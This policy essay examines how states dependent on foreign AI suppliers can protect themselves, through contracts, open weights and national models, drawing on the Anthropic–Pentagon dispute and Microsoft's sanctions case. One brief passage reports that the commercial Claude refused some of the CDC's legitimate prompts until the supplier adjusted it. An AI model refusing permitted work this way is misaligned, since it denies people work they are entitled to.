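For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

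### When buyer and supplier disagree about limits

The Pentagon had unusual leverage for a buyer in this dispute. It could threaten Anthropic's other business, and Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A ministry in Nairobi that wanted a restriction removed could do little except switch suppliers, probably more slowly than the Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days.

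A friendlier disagreement from 2025 is closer to what most governments will experience. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and the companies supplying the service until the model was usable for the agency's work, and nobody alleged bad faith. Dependent countries usually buy the commercial version too, so a health ministry in Ghana could meet the same refusals when it asked about a dangerous virus. The ministry would need a named person to contact and a deadline for a reply, and a contract can provide both at little cost.

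The restrictions at stake also did little to protect foreigners. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans but allowed some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Estonians, for example, had no part in the negotiation and gained no protection from this ban. A dependent country also cannot rely on a supplier to keep a limit that Washington opposes. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

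### Microsoft's European promise and the prosecutor's email

On 30 April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that if any government, including the US government, ordered the company to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. Microsoft said it would put this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to use them to keep services running if it lost.

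Meinhardt and colleagues argue that by making such promises, Microsoft and Amazon implicitly admit that they remain under US jurisdiction. Microsoft also lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which can make stored data unreadable to the company. But this protects only the data, so a ministry that holds its own keys can still lose the service.

Two weeks after Smith's announcement, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump had imposed sanctions on Khan that February, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and American companies may not provide services to people under such sanctions. The Associated Press also reported that Khan moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider.

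Microsoft disputed this impression, saying it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft email. They differ over whether Microsoft cut him off, and the company's wording does not make clear who closed the account. The court might have closed it to protect everyone else's service. Microsoft's statement would then be accurate, but the prosecutor would still have lost his email because of US sanctions.

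Microsoft's April promise might not have helped Khan even if the court had had it in a contract. The promise concerned orders to stop cloud operations in Europe, whereas the sanctions prohibited dealings with one man. The court is also an international organisation, not a national government. A ministry that wants protection in such a case should ask for a clause that covers individual officials as well as the whole service. Microsoft later said it had changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four judges at the court whom the United States sanctioned that June. By October, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

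### What a usable guarantee contains

A promise that a model will be "neutral" or "safe" is hard to enforce because the two sides can disagree about whether the supplier has kept it. A usable guarantee of a model's behaviour needs six more specific things.

| Element | What it does | Nearest real example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed model version | Keeps answers from changing without the buyer's consent | The Pentagon's copies of Claude, which Anthropic could not alter |
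| Notice of changes | Gives the buyer time to test a new version | The draft US clause |
| Agreed tests | Define what counts as a breach | The Pentagon tested each new Claude model; the draft US clause allows secret tests |
| Audit rights | Let the buyer check instructions, filters and records | The US memorandum, for system prompts and filters; the draft clause, for technical documents |
| Remedy | Gives the supplier a reason to comply | Termination under the US memorandum; removal costs in the draft clause |
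| Weights held by a third party | Keep the model available if the supplier stops | Microsoft's backup code in Switzerland, though this is software, not a promised set of model weights |

The most important term is one that keeps the model version fixed, because the other terms are hard to use if the model keeps changing. Suppose Estonia tests a model on 500 questions about its history, language and borders before buying it, and the contract allows no more than ten wrong answers. The test is useful only if students get the version that Estonia tested. The contract should also fix the system prompt and filters, because a supplier can change a model's answers without changing its weights, as xAI did with Grok's politics. If the supplier wants to replace the model, Estonia should be able to test the new one on the same questions and keep the old one until the new one passes.

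A frozen model, however, falls behind newer ones and may keep security flaws that the supplier has fixed elsewhere, which was partly the appeals court's point about amber. A supplier of hosted models also has to keep computers running for old versions that few customers use. A realistic contract might guarantee that a version stays available and unchanged for a year or two, except for urgent security repairs, which the supplier must report within days.

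If the supplier knows the questions in an agreed test, it can train the model to answer those correctly while still getting similar ones wrong. The buyer could therefore agree on the subjects and the pass mark but keep most of the questions secret, as the draft US clause would allow. The buyer would also need an arbitrator for disputed answers, because a summary of a strike is much harder to judge than the date of a treaty.

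Software buyers have long used escrow, in which an independent agent keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt. In an escrow for a model, the supplier would deposit the weights and the software needed to run them, update the deposit with each new version, and agree with the buyer on the events that trigger release. The buyer would need enough computers to run the model and should rehearse the handover.

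No maker of a leading proprietary model appears to have offered a government such an escrow arrangement. The memorandum advises American agencies not to demand weights where practicable, and the March draft lets the supplier keep ownership of the base model. Companies have good reasons to refuse, because a stolen copy would give away years of work and could not be recalled. An escrow agent would also have to guard the copy against foreign intelligence services. An open-weight model gives the buyer most of what an escrow would, immediately and without an agent, but it is usually weaker than the leading proprietary models.

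### The supplier's own state

A supplier cannot validly promise to break the law of its own country. If the US government prohibits an American company from serving Kenya, a contract with Kenya will not protect the company's managers from prosecution. The company will stop the service, and Kenya can at best claim money. A Chinese company could not lawfully promise to ignore an order from Beijing either. Froman considers it settled in the United States since June that the government, not the company, decides which models or uses are too dangerous.

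A claim for money may fail too. Commercial contracts commonly excuse a party that cannot perform because of events beyond its control, and they often list government orders among those events. Many technology contracts also make the service subject to export law and limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over a set period. A ministry that paid $1.2 million a year and won a full refund of 19 days' fees would receive about $62,000, which might not cover the staff time needed to move one benefits system to another model.

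The June 2026 order is the closest thing to a test. Woodward and Rogoyski report a lack of contractual claims, but this is only moderate evidence about what a government could negotiate, because most customers had probably accepted standard terms. It does show what a country gets if it signs the standard contract and relies on the courts afterwards.

Contesting an order in court, as Microsoft promises to do, would have been too slow in June unless a judge had acted unusually fast. Anthropic, for example, asked the appeals court in Washington on 11 March to suspend its designation. The court took 28 days to refuse, longer than the whole June cut-off, and gave its final ruling 200 days after Anthropic filed the case. It also said it would not lightly override the Pentagon's security judgments during an active conflict. Courts would probably defer in the same way if a foreign customer's supplier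 challenged an export order.

Escrow has the same problem. Sending weights abroad is an export, so a government that can stop the service may also be able to forbid the deposit. Even if the copy is already in Switzerland, the American supplier could not lawfully help release it after a ban, and US export rules can also restrict the transfer of American technology between foreign countries. The safest arrangement would give the buyer its own working copy, with any necessary licence, before a dispute begins. The US government could still block updates and might threaten anyone who kept using the copy.

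Within these limits, a supplier can promise to tell the customer about an order as soon as the law allows, to apply for a licence or exemption on the customer's behalf, and to help the customer move to another model. It could also promise to pay a fixed sum if a government order stops the service, since paying compensation would not itself disobey the order, though sanctions might block the payment. Few suppliers would agree to pay such compensation at an affordable price, because one order could bring claims from every foreign customer on the same day. An insurer would face the same problem.

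A supplier can keep promises about a model's behaviour more easily than promises about access, as long as its own government does not object. Washington has no obvious reason to stop OpenAI from keeping a tutor in Estonian schools on one version or giving notice of a new system prompt, so a clause on such matters can work for years. If the government does object, the clause should at least require the company to say that the model's behaviour has changed and, where the law allows, why. The ministry could then stop using the model before it gave citizens answers that nobody in the country had approved.

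## Comparing national models, open weights and contracts

A contract that guarantees a hosted model's behaviour cannot keep the model running if an export order forbids it, and open weights and national models also have weaknesses. The table compares how the three responses handle four possible failures: sudden loss of access, political slant in the model, unannounced changes that alter its answers, and an end to new versions.

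| Failure | National model trained from scratch | Foreign open weights run at home | Hosted foreign model with a behaviour guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden loss of access | Strong: the weights are at home, though replacement chips come from abroad | Strong if machines and staff are ready, because nobody can recall the copy | Weak: the supplier must obey its own government and will at best pay compensation |
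| Built-in political slant | Fairly strong: the builder chooses the text and the rules, but foreign models may write some of the training examples | Mixed: further training removes refusals much better than it removes selective emphasis | Mixed: the buyer can test a model and reject it, but cannot retrain it |
| Unannounced change of behaviour | Strong against foreign changes: only people at home can make one | Strong: the copy changes only when its holder changes it | Moderate: a fixed version and notice periods help, but the buyer has to detect any breach |
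| End of future releases | Moderate: the builder can train a successor for as long as the state keeps paying | Weak: the old copy still works but falls behind | Weak: a contract can keep an old version available for a year or two, but the supplier state can block the next one |

The first column covers countries that train a model from scratch, as Switzerland and South Korea do. Ukraine's and Singapore's models start from foreign weights, so they are closer to the second column on political slant and future releases.

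The national model's lead is smaller than it appears in the table. Its advantage on slant depends on someone checking the model for slant, and a government can also use its control over the model to add its own slant.

The two cheaper responses, contracts and open weights, work well together. A ministry that uses a hosted model under contract and keeps a tested open-weight copy in reserve is protected against a sudden loss of access and most unannounced changes. This does not correct a slant that both models share, and the ministry still relies on foreign developers for the next generation. Only continued training at home would end that reliance, so the cost of training matters a great deal.

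### Money, time and capability

Training one of the leading models of 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski, who also cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. Training needs a cluster of around 100,000 chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

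A country that paid this once would soon fall behind again. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend held, a country that matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget flat would in two years be spending about a twelfth as much as they do (1 ÷ 3.5²). Growth may now be slowing, because power, capital and data are becoming scarce. A fixed budget does buy a better model each year, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, but the leaders use the same methods and also spend more.

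| Response | Money | Time | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading model trained at home | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model, on machines that cost billions | Several years to build the machines and the team | Level with the leaders only while spending keeps pace |
| Smaller national model from scratch | About $350 million for South Korea's contest | About five months from the choice of teams to the first results | At most 79% of the leader's score for the three remaining Korean teams |
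| Foreign open weights, adapted | Under $10 million to adapt a model, plus machines to run it | Probably weeks or months | Enough for most office work, but well behind in cyber security |
| Hosted model with a behaviour guarantee | Usage fees, lawyers and a testing team | Probably months of negotiation | The leading models, minus whatever their filters block |

A programme costs more than a single model. Singapore's government put roughly $52 million into SEA-LION at its launch, according to Tanner and colleagues.

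The weights of an open model are usually free, and the machines to run them are affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, a range derived from the cluster figures, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3.2 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more. They would draw around 100 kilowatts, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost between $110,000 and $150,000 a year. But one such installation could not serve a whole government. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national service for sensitive work at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

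How much capability a country gives up depends on the work. In the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the model completed the simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In another test, with 41 known weaknesses in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so a foreign customer with an ordinary subscription would get less help from those models than the testers did.

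Much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs or reviewing code, does not need a leading model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a workshop held five days after the June order, reports that many governments have yet to choose between "good enough" AI and the best available, and that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

### What the published strategies recommend

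None of the main published strategies recommends full self-sufficiency. They differ over how far a country should prepare for its suppliers to fail it.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose the most thorough preparation for restrictions on access to foreign models. Their layered strategy combines access guarantees negotiated between governments, domestic computers to run models on, open weights as a hedge, capacity shared with other countries, skilled people, and basic cyber security. An organisation would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open model in reserve, storing the weights itself and regularly practising the switch. Governments would ask the United States to publish criteria for any restriction, consult them in advance, make exceptions for allies, and provide remedies.

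They estimate the cost of four attainable kinds of sovereignty and name the risk each addresses: the withdrawal of a foreign model, foreign access to sensitive data, the market's neglect of local needs, and the inability to evaluate a model. Political slant is not among these risks. A country that followed this plan could keep its AI running through a crisis without learning how its models describe its borders, unless it also asked its testing team to check.

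In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) worry more about countries that fail to use the best AI. They define sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices and describe a trilemma. A state wants control over its systems, access to the best capability, and consistent policies across regulation, industry, spending and diplomacy, but it cannot maximise all three. Access to leading models and computing power comes first among their seven recommendations. They cite estimates that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and everyone else 10%, which gives a concentration index of about 5,900. Writing five months before the June order, they advised keeping a fallback for critical services, but the order makes that advice look more urgent than they suggested.

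Tanner and colleagues call their approach "managed interdependence". A country accepts that it will depend on others and uses alliances, common technical standards and purchasing rules to make whatever it depends on easier to replace. They warn that a country that builds its own systems may end up with expensive ones that few people use.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share whatever needs great scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each kept control of its own applications and language. The proposal concentrates on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and transport, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The case for building another general chatbot is weaker, according to the paper,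 because Chinese open weights are nearly as good as the leading models and cost very little.

The plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funds amount to tens of billions. By comparison, five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. Brookings proposes using money that governments already spend. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1% of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories".

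Timing is also a problem. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028, and Noetra, the Japanese project that would anchor the coalition, plans to have its main robotics model in about 2030. Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would leave it exposed to American export rules.

Washington might also resist a European and Asian coalition. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell countries in an American-led supply-chain group that they cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was apparently a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a European and Asian coalition too. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter. According to Stanford FSI, the United States might also offer countries separate deals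 to keep such a coalition from forming.

Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed products now sold as "sovereign" by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that these often change how countries depend on the sellers without ending that dependence. Nvidia has helped set up what it calls AI factories in 25 countries. A government that buys one owns the machines and can keep its data at home, but switching to another chipmaker later would mean rewriting a lot of software. Smaller companies that present themselves as local alternatives usually rely on Nvidia's chips, an American cloud or a foreign model. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay, one of the researchers, compares switching suppliers to changing cable companies, except that a country's entire AI infrastructure depends on the supplier.

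Several of these advisers receive money from the companies they write about. Stanford HAI has had support from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Landay is a consultant to Google. Brookings has similar donors, and Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American cloud company Oracle, has been a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute. Advice to accept some dependence suits all these companies. But Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no funding from outside their university, also conclude that small states cannot train leading models. The donors' interests give more reason for caution when a report goes on to recommend that these states secure access to American models first.

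### The case for accepting dependence

Small countries import their airliners and most of their medicines, and hardly anyone thinks they should make their own. Countries grow richer by specialising in what they do well and buying the rest. A government that spends $300 million on a second-rate language model cannot spend that money on nurses, or on teaching its officials to use a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski take the danger of being cut off very seriously, but still think a poorer state would almost certainly gain more protection by securing its basic infrastructure than by training models.

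Suppliers also depend on their foreign customers. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its sales. A long cut-off would hurt these companies and drive buyers to their rivals, which is one reason the June order lasted only 19 days.

National AI projects often fail to make a country independent. According to an index by the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of these projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country might do better to make itself useful to its suppliers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best. Chatham House thinks cheap energy may give middle powers their best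 bargaining position, and it describes the UAE's alignment with the United States as "a strategic choice" made from a position of strength.

This argument is persuasive for most everyday uses of AI. If a ministry loses the chatbot that edits its letters, officials can edit them themselves until they find another. The argument is much weaker for a service whose interruption would do serious harm before anyone could replace it, such as a system that helps doctors set drug doses.

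The suppliers' need for customers protects a small country less than it seems to. A cut-off costs the companies revenue, but the US government gives the order, and in June it did so against the company's wishes. A country that provides 0.1% of a supplier's revenue also has little protection if the order names it alone, because the supplier keeps the other 99.9%. Few small states could copy the bargain made by the UAE, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 and accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Bargaining power can also be temporary. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to threaten to withhold a scarce mineral or cheap electricity only once, because its partners will then look for other sources.

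Specialisation also depends on buyers being able to switch suppliers, which they cannot do if one government controls every realistic alternative. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models alarmed American companies, and a group representing 179 founders and firms wrote to the administration in protest. A ministry that relies on an American model and keeps a Chinese one in reserve on an American cloud could lose access to both through decisions made in Washington. It would be in a much better position if it had already stored the Chinese model's weights on its own machines.

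One possible defense of dependence is that export controls on software usually leak, as those on encryption did in the 1990s. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that controls can take years to fail, and a country locked out in the meantime could suffer real harm.

The economic argument also has little bearing on how a model behaves. A maker of bad engines loses sales because airlines notice the faults and buy elsewhere, but citizens rarely notice when a model's summary of a war is slanted, so its supplier loses no sales. Accepting dependence is therefore reasonable only where someone on the buyer's side regularly tests the model's output.

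### What the United States asks for itself

On 5 June 2026, a week before the order that cut off foreign users of Claude, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It sets out how the American armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI, and it complains that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Its demands cover all four failures:

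- Loss of access: no company or adversary may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions.
- Political slant: the agencies may not develop or use American AI to embed ideological bias or censor free speech.
- Unannounced change: no company may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Future releases: agencies had 120 days to update their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

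The agencies are to secure the first and third of these "through contractual clauses or other means". They should use commercial or open-source models from varied suppliers, and they may customise models or build their own where commercial products do not meet their needs. The memorandum also calls for standard test methods and a plan to give the agencies enough computing power.

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the United States has itself adopted the posture they recommend to the countries that depend on it. A foreign ministry that asks for a second supplier and a copy nobody can switch off is harder to dismiss as paranoid or protectionist when Washington wants the same protection against companies already subject to its own laws.

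Smaller states lack the leverage to copy the policy's enforcement, however. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year at a time. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the policy's main principles will become contract terms. A small country would have to rely more on the "other means", above all on holding its own copy of a model.

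### A country of ten million

A hypothetical European country of ten million people is allied with the United States and has its own language and no large AI company. Its government wants to use AI in four public services, and the worst possible failure is different for each.

| Use | Main arrangement | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax helpline | Open weights on state machines, with the tax rules to look up | A second copy at another site, then telephone staff |
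| School tutoring | Hosted leading model, fixed for each school year; an adapted open model for history and civics | The adapted open model for every subject |
| Military planning | Stored weights on the forces' own disconnected machines | An earlier stored version, then staff officers |
| Public broadcasting | Several models of different origin, under the broadcaster's control | Journalists work without AI |

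The tax helpline has to be accurate and confidential, and it must keep running through the week before the filing deadline. It does not need a leading model, because the system can look up the relevant rule. If a million taxpayers each ask three questions in the last 60 days before the deadline, the helpline will answer 50,000 a day, fewer than the 80,000 exchanges a day that Airbnb's assistant already handles with Qwen models. How a model answers questions about Taiwan hardly matters here, so the tax office can choose whichever open model gets the most answers right in the national language.

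The tax office needs machines at a second site, and the law may have to allow that site to be abroad. HFS Research, a consultancy, reports that when Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain was struck in March 2026, some customers could not move their work elsewhere because data-residency rules tied it to that region.

A day without the tutor does little harm, since the pupils still have teachers, but a slant in its answers could influence a generation of children. The education ministry buys a leading hosted model for mathematics and science, assuming it will explain them better than the open model. The contract fixes the model's version and instructions from September to June, and the ministry tests any replacement over the summer with questions it keeps secret. If the open model tutors just as well, the ministry can drop the hosted one.

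The ministry needs more control over models used for history and civics. If a hosted model presents the country's past from a neighbour's point of view, the ministry cannot retrain it, but it can adapt an open model and connect it to approved textbooks. Historians from outside the government should help write the test questions, because otherwise the ruling party could replace a foreign slant with its own.

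The armed forces may need their model most during a crisis in which a supplier state disagrees with them, so they keep the weights on machines with no outside connection. European or American weights are safer here, because a model that tends to repeat Beijing's or Moscow's positions could distort a threat assessment. A weaker model is good enough for supply schedules that officers check anyway. For cyber defence, where attackers may have the best models, the forces also pay for a leading hosted model, keep secret material out of it, and plan for losing access to it.

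The public broadcaster can survive an outage, but a slant in its reporting would reach the whole country. A national model run by a ministry would be a poor remedy, because the broadcaster is supposed to be independent of the government. The broadcaster's editors use AI for subtitles, translation and searching the archive, while journalists write and check the news. When an American and a Chinese model summarise the same event differently, an editor knows what to check. Agreement between them is weak evidence that the summaries are unbiased, because models from different countries share many biases when they work in the same language. Apertus would be a useful third model because its training text is public.

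The EU is considering a cruder way of sorting such uses. According to *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, published by Tech Policy Press, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive systems. That would suit the armed forces and perhaps the tax office. It might do little for the broadcaster, because most of its data are not secret and the ownership of a data centre does not determine what a model writes.

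Suppose the four services need 1,000 chips between them, with a separate set for the armed forces. At the prices above, the chips would cost $30 million to $50 million, or $3 to $5 per inhabitant, and the country would have to replace them every few years. Testing and skilled staff would add tens of millions of dollars a year, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. One testing team could serve all four services and share its work on security and mathematics with neighbouring countries, but it would have to write its own questions about the country's history, language and borders.
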